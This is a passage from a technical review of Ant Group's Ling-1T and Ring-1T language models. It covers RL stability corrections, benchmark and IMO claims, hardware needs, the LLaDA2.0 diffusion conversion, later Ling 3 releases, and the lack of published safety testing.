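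For Ring-1T, the technical report shows only training curves. The gradients and the gap between engines grew quickly under GRPO but stayed under control with IcePop. The curves show that IcePop made training more stable, but not how much it added to the final scores. A smaller gap may not mean better learning. *Deconstructing Off-Policy Ratios* (2026) compared two methods on a search task that ended with almost the same small gap, although one learned considerably more than the other.

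In later work at Ant, Guo, Sun and colleagues (2026) observed that the gap widened as training continued, while IcePop dropped fewer tokens. They traced part of the problem to the fixed range, which treats rare and common tokens alike. IcePop drops a token whose probability falls from 0.001 to 0.0004, a ratio of 0.4, although the difference hardly matters. It keeps a token whose probability falls from 0.9 to 0.5, a ratio of 0.56. Their replacement, KPop, reduces each engine's prediction to two outcomes, this token or any other, and calculates the KL divergence between them. By that measure, the second difference is more than a thousand times larger than the first.

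Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, ran a longer test on a 104B-parameter model. Without a correction, training collapsed within about 800 steps. IcePop postponed the collapse to around step 2,700. The researchers prevented it with a simpler correction, which divided the training engine's current probability by the inference engine's original one and capped the result at 5. Their setting was harder than Ring-1T's, because the model had no supervised reasoning stage first and the method deliberately amplified unlikely tokens. Still, IcePop seems to delay the problem more than it solves it. *Every Step Evolves* itself lists the remaining mismatch as a latent source of instability.

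Zhao and colleagues report that other developers have used the method, including the Chinese company Zhipu for GLM-5 and Baidu for ERNIE-4.5-VL.

### Long rollouts and mixed model versions

Rollouts vary greatly in length, so in a simple system every GPU waits for the longest one to finish. C3PO++ gives each training step a token budget. Once the completed rollouts reach the budget, generation stops and the software updates the model. Unfinished rollouts go into a buffer, and the updated model continues them in the next step. The software discards rollouts that stay unfinished for too many steps.

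The Ling Team reports that this made the rollout phase about 2.5 times faster and whole steps about 1.5 times faster. The two figures are consistent if rollouts originally took about 56% of each step.

A drawback is that one rollout may contain text from several versions of the model. An old version may make an early mistake, while the reward at the end adjusts the current one. IcePop's formula assumes that a single old version wrote the whole rollout, and the report does not explain which probabilities the software uses for the earlier parts. Discarding the slowest rollouts could also remove attempts at the hardest problems. In the team's comparison, the rewards and benchmark scores stayed close to those of the slower system, so any harm was probably small during that test.

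ASystem, the software underlying the training, runs generation and training together and takes about 100 milliseconds to start isolated environments for testing code. It sends updated parameters directly to the inference engines in under ten seconds according to one passage of the report, and in under one second according to another.

### Ant's scores

The table sets some of Ring-1T's results beside those of four other thinking models and Ant's earlier figures for Ling-1T.

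| Test | Ling-1T | Ring-1T | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Qwen3-235B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 (high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 70.42 | 93.40 | 89.06 | 92.30 | 88.00 | 94.60 |
| HMMT 2025 | 47.08 | 86.72 | 86.10 | 83.90 | 82.50 | 93.30 |
| LiveCodeBench | 61.68 | 78.30 | 75.33 | 75.72 | 70.65 | 80.60 |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 43.81 | 55.94 | 40.62 | 48.12 | 45.44 | 65.70 |
| ZebraLogic | 90.80 | 95.15 | 96.33 | 97.03 | 92.40 | 98.00 |
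| Aider | 83.65 | 78.57 | 92.86 | 88.91 | 94.36 | 95.49 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 72.98 | 78.63 | 81.00 | 81.10 | 86.40 | 86.05 |
| MMLU-Pro | – | 80.54 | 85.00 | 84.40 | 85.62 | 86.21 |

Reasoning training helped most in competition mathematics. Ring-1T scores 23 points higher than Ling-1T on AIME and almost 40 higher on HMMT, but fewer than 6 higher on GPQA, where specialist knowledge matters more. It comes last of the five thinking models on Aider, GPQA, MMLU-Pro, AGIEval, TriviaQA and IFEval. Its reported Aider score is also lower than Ling-1T's, though the two reports may have used different versions of the test.

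Part of the GPQA deficit may come from the test conditions. Ant gave Ring-1T a 32,000-token window for this test and took three rivals' scores from their developers' documents. But GPT-5 scored more than 7 points higher than Ring-1T, and the table does not mark its score as coming from its developer's documents.

Ring-1T's ARC-AGI-1 score does not show how well it handles an unfamiliar type of puzzle, because the team had trained it on puzzles of the same type. The second training stage included visual pattern puzzles, and the team built some of the logic problems with a public generator for puzzles from the ARC collection.

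On CodeForces, Ring-1T has the highest rating of the five:

| | Ring-1T | DeepSeek-V3.1-Terminus | Qwen3-235B | GPT-5 (high) | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rating | 2088 | 2073 | 2055 | 1918 | 1837 |
| Percentile | 97.85 | 97.76 | 97.55 | 86.18 | 93.47 |

GPT-5 has a higher rating than Gemini but a lower percentile. If the percentiles followed the ratings, GPT-5's would be about 95. Averaging percentiles over separate contests could produce this if GPT-5 did very badly in a few of them, but one of its two figures may be a misprint. Ring-1T's lead over the other two open models is at most 33 points. Ant estimated the ratings from 14 second-division contests, using its own test cases. The highest possible rating was 2209, which leaves little room to separate strong models.

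### Outside scores

Independent results are close to Ant's figures for Ling-1T but less close for Ring-1T. Opper's page on Ling-1T lists scores of 71% on AIME 2025, 72% on GPQA and 68% on LiveCodeBench, which appear to come from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks language models. The AIME and GPQA scores are within about a point of Ant's. The LiveCodeBench score is 6 points higher, perhaps because the test used different problems.

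A similar listing, LLMBase's *Ling-1T vs Ring-1T*, puts Ring-1T ahead on AIME 2025 and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions, but puts Ling-1T ahead on GPQA, MMLU-Pro and LiveCodeBench. It lists Ling-1T at 71.9% on GPQA, so Ring-1T's score must be more than 6 points below the 78.63% Ant reported. On LiveCodeBench, Ant's results instead put Ring-1T ahead by almost 17 points. A shorter output limit could explain these differences, since it would cut off a thinking model before it reached an answer. Until someone explains them, Ring-1T's advantage over Ling-1T is well supported only for competition mathematics.

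### The Olympiad claim

Ant also claims a silver-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a competition for school students with six problems worth 7 points each. According to *Every Step Evolves*, Ring-1T solved Problems 1, 3, 4 and 5 on its first attempt, without running code or using a proof checker. It answered 4048 on Problem 6, where the correct answer is 2112.

The report contradicts itself on Problem 2. The introduction counts a partial proof as part of "a single submission", but the results section places a nearly complete proof on the third attempt. Huanqiu's release-day article, *蚂蚁发布并开源万亿参数思考模型Ring-1T,综合能力逼近GPT-5*, also mentions the third attempt, so the results section is probably right.

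Four perfect solutions earn 28 points, the minimum for silver in 2025. Losing one point would have meant bronze, unless the first attempt earned any points on Problem 2 or 6. The medal therefore depends on the grading, but the report does not name a grader. Google DeepMind (2025) had IMO coordinators mark its model's solutions, which earned 35 points, a gold-medal score. ByteDance Seed wrote its silver-level proofs in Lean, a language in which software checks every step.

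The one solution that Ant printed, for Problem 1, has a gap. The problem asks which values of k are possible when n lines cover a triangular grid of points and exactly k of the lines are "sunny", meaning not parallel to any side of the triangle. Ring-1T correctly answers 0, 1 or 3. Its proof relies on two claims to exclude other values. The first is that the non-sunny lines leave at least k(k+1)/2 points uncovered, and the second is that a sunny line can cover at most (k+1)/2 of those points, rounded down.

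The second step works only if the uncovered points form a smaller triangle. Take n = 4 and k = 2, with x = 2 and y = 2 as the other lines. One sunny line can then pass through the uncovered points (1,3) and (4,1), although under the argument it could pass through only one. Two sunny lines still cannot cover all five uncovered points, so the answer is still correct, but the proof doesn't deal with such cases. The usual fix is to show that for n ≥ 4 one line must run along an edge of the triangle, then remove that line and repeat. A strict grader would probably have deducted marks.

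The published defence of the grading concerns a later model, Ring-2.5-1T. On that model's page, Alicia-Ross's *Are IMO results reliable?* cited doubts from a former IMO silver medallist and asked whether professionals had checked the proofs. inclusionAI replied that several gold medallists of the Chinese Mathematical Olympiad had cross-checked the results, but did not name them.

Ring-1T also had help from AWorld, Ant's framework for running several AI agents together, so the silver claim is about the two combined. Such help can make a large difference. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* describes a system of prompts that makes a model check and revise its own proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok-4 and GPT-5 each solved five of the six problems with this system, but scored only 21% to 38% when the best of 32 attempts was chosen without it. The 2025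 problems were also unusually easy to do well on, since Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* counts only one hard problem where most years have two.

### From Ring-1T to Ring-Zero

Ring-2.5-1T addressed two weaknesses that the Ling Team had acknowledged in Ring-1T: the amount of compute needed to generate long reasoning and a limited ability to use tools. According to SGLang's *Ring-2.5-1T*, a guide to running the model, most layers use a form of attention that needs less compute, which more than triples generation speed for texts over 32,000 tokens. The model activates 63B parameters per token, up from about 50B. Training now also rewarded rigour within the reasoning, because a flawed proof can pass if only the final answer is checked. inclusionAI's *Ring-2.5-1T* model card reports gold-level results at the IMO and its Chinese counterpart, and marks them "self-tested".

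Ant trained Ring-2.6-1T by running generation and updates at the same time. This avoids waiting but increases the mixing of model versions. *Ling and Ring 2.6 Technical Report* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) names KPop as the method that keeps such training stable, whereas inclusionAI's *Ring-2.6-1T* model card names IcePop. The card gives a GPQA score of 88.27, almost 10 points above Ring-1T's.

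Tang and colleagues tested whether a trillion-parameter model needs the supervised first stage. They started reinforcement learning from the base model of Ling-2.5-1T and gradually raised the answer limit from 4,000 to 64,000 tokens. The model reached 83.3% on AIME 2025 after 3,600 steps, compared with 63.5% after 5,200 steps for the 104B model. They then collected the trained model's shortest correct answers, cut the redundant parts, fine-tuned the original base model on them and resumed reinforcement learning. The score rose to 91.6%, close to Ring-1T's 93.40%.

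They describe the process as free of human-annotated data, but the reward still depends on reference answers. The mid-training data for Ling 2.0's base models also included a great deal of written reasoning. If the same is true of Ling-2.5, the model did not have to learn reasoning from scratch.

The researchers also measured how often at least one of 1,024 attempts at a problem succeeded. This figure rose early in training and then levelled off, while the success rate of single attempts kept rising. Later training therefore mostly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally.

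## Running, converting and building on the open weights

### What Ant released

Ling-1T and Ring-1T are available on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, under the MIT licence. The licence lets people use, change and sell them as long as they keep the copyright notice. Ant also published a code repository for each model family. AReaL, the reinforcement learning framework inside ASystem, is open source too.

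Ant describes the training data but has not released it. *Every Activation Boosted* lists 2.7 trillion tokens of deduplicated GitHub code, of which the team rated 600 billion as top quality, and more than 1.8 trillion tokens of mathematics. Some sources are public, such as the CulturaX and WanJuan datasets behind much of the multilingual text, but the Ling Team calls its mathematical web data proprietary. Developers can run the models and train them further, but they cannot reproduce them or search the full training data for benchmark questions.

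### Memory and hardware

Even idle experts have to stay in memory, because the router may pick any of them for the next token. In FP8, which uses one byte per parameter, a trillion parameters take about 1,000 GB. A typical server has eight GPUs, or 640 GB of memory at 80 GB each. Ling-1T therefore needs two such servers in FP8 and four in BF16. The Ling Team had to extend its own evaluation software to spread one model over several machines.

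Conversations also take up memory, because attention stores a key and a value for every token in each of the 80 layers. With 8 key-value heads of 128 numbers each, that is 2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840 numbers per token, or 0.33 MB in BF16. A conversation of 128,000 tokens therefore needs about 42 GB. Two servers have 280 GB left after loading the FP8 weights, enough for six conversations of that length if nothing else needed the space. This limit affects Ring-1T more than Ling-1T, because Ring-1T's reasoning passages can run to tens of thousands of tokens.

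According to *蚂蚁百灵开源Ling-3.1-flash* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, Ant has since shrunk the weights of a newer model, the 560B-parameter Ling-3.1-flash, from 534 GB to 292 GB. The team stored the routed experts in MXFP4, a 4-bit format in which every 32 numbers share a scale, and kept the dense layers in FP8. This reduced the number of Hopper GPUs needed from eight to four. In a test on four GPUs, the model handled 1.36 requests per second, averaging 8,500 input tokens and 800 output tokens each, or roughly 1,100 output tokens per second across all users.

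The same method would reduce Ling-1T to about 540 GB, small enough for one server with eight 80 GB GPUs.

| Format for Ling-1T | Weights | 80 GB GPUs for the weights alone |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 2,000 GB | 25 |
| FP8 | 1,000 GB | 13 |
| MXFP4 for routed experts, FP8 for the rest | about 540 GB | 7 |

Rounding to 4 bits can cost accuracy, however, and the coverage of Ling-3.1-flash includes no scores that compare the compressed model with the original.

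### Turning Ling into a diffusion model

In the most ambitious published reuse of the Ling 2.0 weights, researchers from Ant and four universities converted the base versions of Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0 into diffusion language models (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2025, *LLaDA2.0*). Ling is autoregressive, so it produces one token at a time from left to right. A diffusion language model starts with a row of masked tokens and fills them in over several passes, often many tokens per pass.

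They used block diffusion, a compromise between the two approaches. The model writes blocks of text from left to right but fills in the tokens within each block by diffusion. In training, the software masks some tokens in a block and the model has to restore them:

loss = − average of (1/m) × Σ log p(masked token | earlier blocks, visible tokens in this block)

Here m is the probability of masking each token, chosen at random between 0 and 1. The factor 1/m gives each masked token more weight when fewer tokens are masked.

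If each block has only one token, masking it leaves no visible tokens in the block, so the model must predict it from the earlier text alone, as Ling already does. The loss also equals the ordinary next-token loss on average, because the software masks the token with probability m and multiplies its loss by 1/m. An autoregressive model is therefore a block diffusion model with a block size of 1, so the conversion can start at that size and enlarge the blocks.

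1. **Growing blocks.** The block size rises from 1 to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096 tokens, with a moderate amount of training at each size. At 4,096 the block is the whole training sequence, so the model fills gaps using the text on both sides.
2. **Long training at full size.** Most of the learning happens here because it is cheaper. With smaller blocks, the software has to process a masked copy and a clean copy of each text together, so that each block can draw on clean versions of the earlier ones. A single block has no earlier ones, and the clean copy can go.
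3. **Shrinking blocks.** The size falls in steps, first to 2,048 and eventually to about 32. Finished blocks no longer change, so a server can store their keys and values and reuse them. Answers can also vary in length.

After this the researchers averaged the best checkpoints, as the Ling Team had done for the original models.

Early in the conversion, the gradients exploded when many tokens were masked. The mask symbol had not appeared in Ling's training, and the numbers representing it had shrunk almost to zero. Resetting those numbers at random might have damaged what the model had learned, so the researchers added random noise to them during the first training steps.

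Bie and colleagues argue that switching abruptly to diffusion would make training unstable and destroy knowledge. That is plausible, but they don't publish scores for a simpler schedule or the total number of training tokens, so it is unclear whether all three phases are necessary, or how much training the conversion saves compared with starting from scratch.

### Keeping documents apart

Training software packs several unrelated documents into one sequence to use the hardware efficiently. If a recipe follows a court judgment, a diffusion model could use words from the recipe to fill gaps in the judgment and learn false connections between them. The document-level mask prevents this by allowing attention only between tokens in the same document.

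When the blocks are smaller than the sequence, the mask also has to hide the words the model must predict. A token in the masked copy of block 3 can attend to the rest of that masked block and to the clean copies of blocks 1 and 2, but not to the clean copy of block 3, which contains those words. The researchers found that this mask helped more than the other techniques they tried for stabilising the conversion.

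### Accepting several tokens at once

When generating text, LLaDA2.0 predicts all the missing tokens in a 32-token block and accepts those with a probability above 0.95. If too few qualify, it accepts a fixed number of the most probable ones. It then runs again with the accepted tokens filled in.

The threshold matters because the model's prediction for one token can't depend on which other tokens are chosen in the same pass. If "New York" and "Los Angeles" are about equally likely, the model could combine them into "New Angeles". Each of these words has a probability of about 0.5, so none passes the threshold. If two tokens pass, the model's estimate of the probability that both are right is at least 0.90.

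A model gains little from this method if its predictions are correct but its confidence in them is low. Once its top choice is correct, ordinary fine-tuning does less and less to raise that confidence. Bie and colleagues therefore added a confidence loss, which reduces the entropy (the spread of the probabilities) for tokens that the model already predicts correctly. Raising the probability of a correct prediction from 0.80 to 0.97, for instance, lets the model accept it immediately. The loss excludes wrong predictions, because more confidence in those would reinforce mistakes.

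Lowering the threshold increases speed but reduces quality. On a selection of tests, LLaDA2.0-mini scored 70.15 and accepted 2.55 tokens per pass at a threshold of 0.95. At 0.85, it scored 67.90 and accepted 3.31 tokens per pass.

### What the conversion cost and gained

The researchers compared the converted models with the finished Ling models on 47 benchmarks. BFCL and Nexus test whether a model can call software functions, HumanEval-CN is a Chinese version of a coding test, and SQuAD tests reading comprehension.

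| Test | Ling-mini-2.0 | LLaDA2.0-mini | Ling-flash-2.0 | LLaDA2.0-flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 47 | 65.77 | 64.34 | 72.15 | 73.18 |
| AIME 2025 | 47.66 | 36.67 | 55.89 | 60.00 |
| GPQA | 56.80 | 47.98 | 67.12 | 61.98 |
| ZebraLogic | 79.85 | 64.20 | 87.60 | 82.30 |
| Aider | 49.62 | 39.85 | 71.43 | 66.92 |
| HumanEval-CN | 71.34 | 78.66 | 74.39 | 89.02 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 75.56 | 86.50 | 81.32 | 90.00 |
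| BFCL v3 | 53.98 | 70.90 | 67.57 | 75.43 |
| Nexus | 34.38 | 35.18 | 36.25 | 50.45 |

The averages show that the conversion preserved most of the models' abilities. LLaDA2.0-flash's one-point lead doesn't show that diffusion is better at the larger size, because it comes from only four tests. These are HumanEval-CN, Nexus, a Chinese reasoning test and MultiPL-E, which covers several programming languages. On the other 43, the two models are level on average. Both converted models also score lower than the originals on GPQA, ZebraLogic and Aider.

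The AIME results are imprecise because the test has only 30 problems. LLaDA2.0 decodes without randomness, and its scores correspond to 11 and 18 correct answers. The small model's loss of 11 points is therefore about three problems, and the large model's gain of 4 points is about one.

Differences in fine-tuning also complicate the comparison. Ling went through reinforcement learning, whereas LLaDA2.0 learned from example answers and then from 1.5 million pairs of better and worse answers. LLaDA2.0's gains in function calling could come from this fine-tuning data instead of from diffusion. Preview versions of the two LLaDA2.0 models averaged only 54.67 and 65.97, so later changes within the project raised the averages by 7 to 10 points, much more than the gap between either finished model and its parent.

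The converted models also handle less text at once than Ling-mini-2.0, which reaches 128,000 tokens. Their native limit is 32,000, and accuracy fell when the researchers extended it to 64,000.

Speed is the main benefit. Across four coding and mathematics tests, LLaDA2.0-flash generated 535 tokens per second when trained with the confidence loss and 383 without it. The two autoregressive models, Ling-flash-2.0 and Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, reached 256 and 237, though the text does not specify which figure belongs to which model. The converted model was at least twice as fast as its parent, Ling-flash-2.0, and the confidence loss accounts for about half of that gain.

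But the models ran on different serving software, dInfer for LLaDA2.0 and SGLang for the others, which may account for some of the difference. Code and mathematics also contain many predictable tokens, which suit parallel decoding. Each pass computes up to 32 positions but accepts only a few tokens. The extra arithmetic adds little time when a GPU would otherwise be waiting for data, but a server with many simultaneous users may already be using all its computing capacity, so the advantage could be much smaller there.

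### From Ling-2.5-1T to Ling-3.2-air

Ant's own successors to Ling-1T remained autoregressive. Ling-2.5-1T, released in February 2026, still had a trillion parameters, but the Ling 3 models that followed in the summer and autumn were smaller.

| Model | Weights released in 2026 | Total parameters | Activated parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-3.0-flash | 7 August | 124B | 5.1B |
| Ling-3.0-tiny | 11 August | 7.9B | 1.3B |
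| Ling-3.1-flash | 15 October | 560B | 25B |
| Ling-3.2-flash | None reported at launch on 5 November | 560B | 25B |
| Ling-3.2-air | 24 November | 124B (language part) | 5.5B |

The 560B models have just over half of Ling-1T's total parameters and about half of its activated parameters. In FP8, they fit on one eight-GPU server. The language part of Ling-3.2-air would fit on two 80 GB GPUs.

On 20 August, Ant also released base models for Ling-3.0-tiny and Ling-3.0-flash, with three checkpoints each. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 explained in *开发者要基座模型，蚂蚁真给了！6大训练关键节点同步开源* (2026) that one checkpoint is from the end of pre-training, another is from the end of mid-training, and the third is the final base model after checkpoint averaging. Researchers can use them to study what each stage contributes or to try other ways of averaging. The two models share a training recipe, so a team can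 test an idea with less compute on the 7.9B model before applying it to the 124B one. The checkpoints are more useful for these purposes than a finished chat model, because a chat model's later tuning is hard to undo.

Ant has tended to sell access to its larger models before releasing their weights. It launched Ling-3.0-flash on 24 July and released the weights two weeks later. Dobler's *Ling-3.1-flash* (2026) reported on 2 October that that model's weights would also follow only after the paid launch, and they came out on 15 October. The model has a context window of up to a million tokens, according to TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model* (2026). In Artificial Analysis's public tests, it scored 41 on the intelligence index and generated about 210 tokens per second.

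Ling-3.2-flash added support for images and video. TechNode's *Ant launches Ling-3.2-flash multimodal model with million-token context* (2026) mentions a chat site and paid programming access, free for the first two weeks, but no downloadable weights. Less than three weeks later, Ant released the weights of the smaller Ling-3.2-air, which also handles images and video. TechNode's *Ant releases Ling-3.2-air multimodal model under MIT license* (2026) reports that, by Ant's own figures, Ling-3.2-air completed 61% of the tasks in AutomationBench-AA, a test of office and browser work, against 15.7% for Ling-3.0-flash-VL.

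### Availability and use

The Ling models are easy to obtain. Ant publishes instructions for running the recent ones on SGLang and vLLM, two common serving programs, and companies such as SiliconFlow host some of the older ones. It is much harder to tell how many people use them. The best-documented derivative, LLaDA2.0, comes largely from Ant. Other Chinese developers have adopted the training method IcePop, but it does not require Ling's weights. 智东西 traces the August release to a developer who had asked for base models on Hugging Face, which shows that some researchers wanted them, but not how many. Even download counts would be weak evidence, because they include repeated and automated downloads.

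A company's security risk depends partly on how it uses a model. Calling Ant's paid service sends the company's data to Ant, which the company can avoid by running the weights on its own servers. Ant also cannot change or withdraw that copy. But the model could still have hidden flaws or biases. Open weights allow people to test for these, but don't ensure that anyone does, and the problems are harder to find without the training data.

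### Safety testing

Ant has published little safety testing. *Every Activation Boosted* covers 36 benchmarks for the finished Ling models, and none of them measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests or resists attempts to get around its safeguards. Its "alignment" category tests writing, conversation and general helpfulness. *Every Step Evolves* also lacks such a test, and the closest it has is HealthBench, which assesses answers to medical questions. The appendices of the two reports add no safety benchmarks, and no outside safety test of either trillion-parameter model has come to light.

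The Ling Team removed toxic and harmful examples from Ring-1T's fine-tuning data and made safety one of the aims of the last training stage. Without test results, nobody can tell how well this worked. The same is true of LLaDA2.0, which Bie and colleagues describe as optimised for safety, although none of their 47 benchmarks tests for safety.

Reuse makes the gap more serious. LLaDA2.0 started from base models, so it did not inherit any safety training that Ling received afterwards. The same applies to any model built on the August checkpoints. Ant warned developers not to offer those base models directly to the public as chatbots, and not to use them in safety-critical applications without further alignment and evaluation. This leaves alignment and evaluation to whoever adapts the model, and the MIT licence does not require them to do either.
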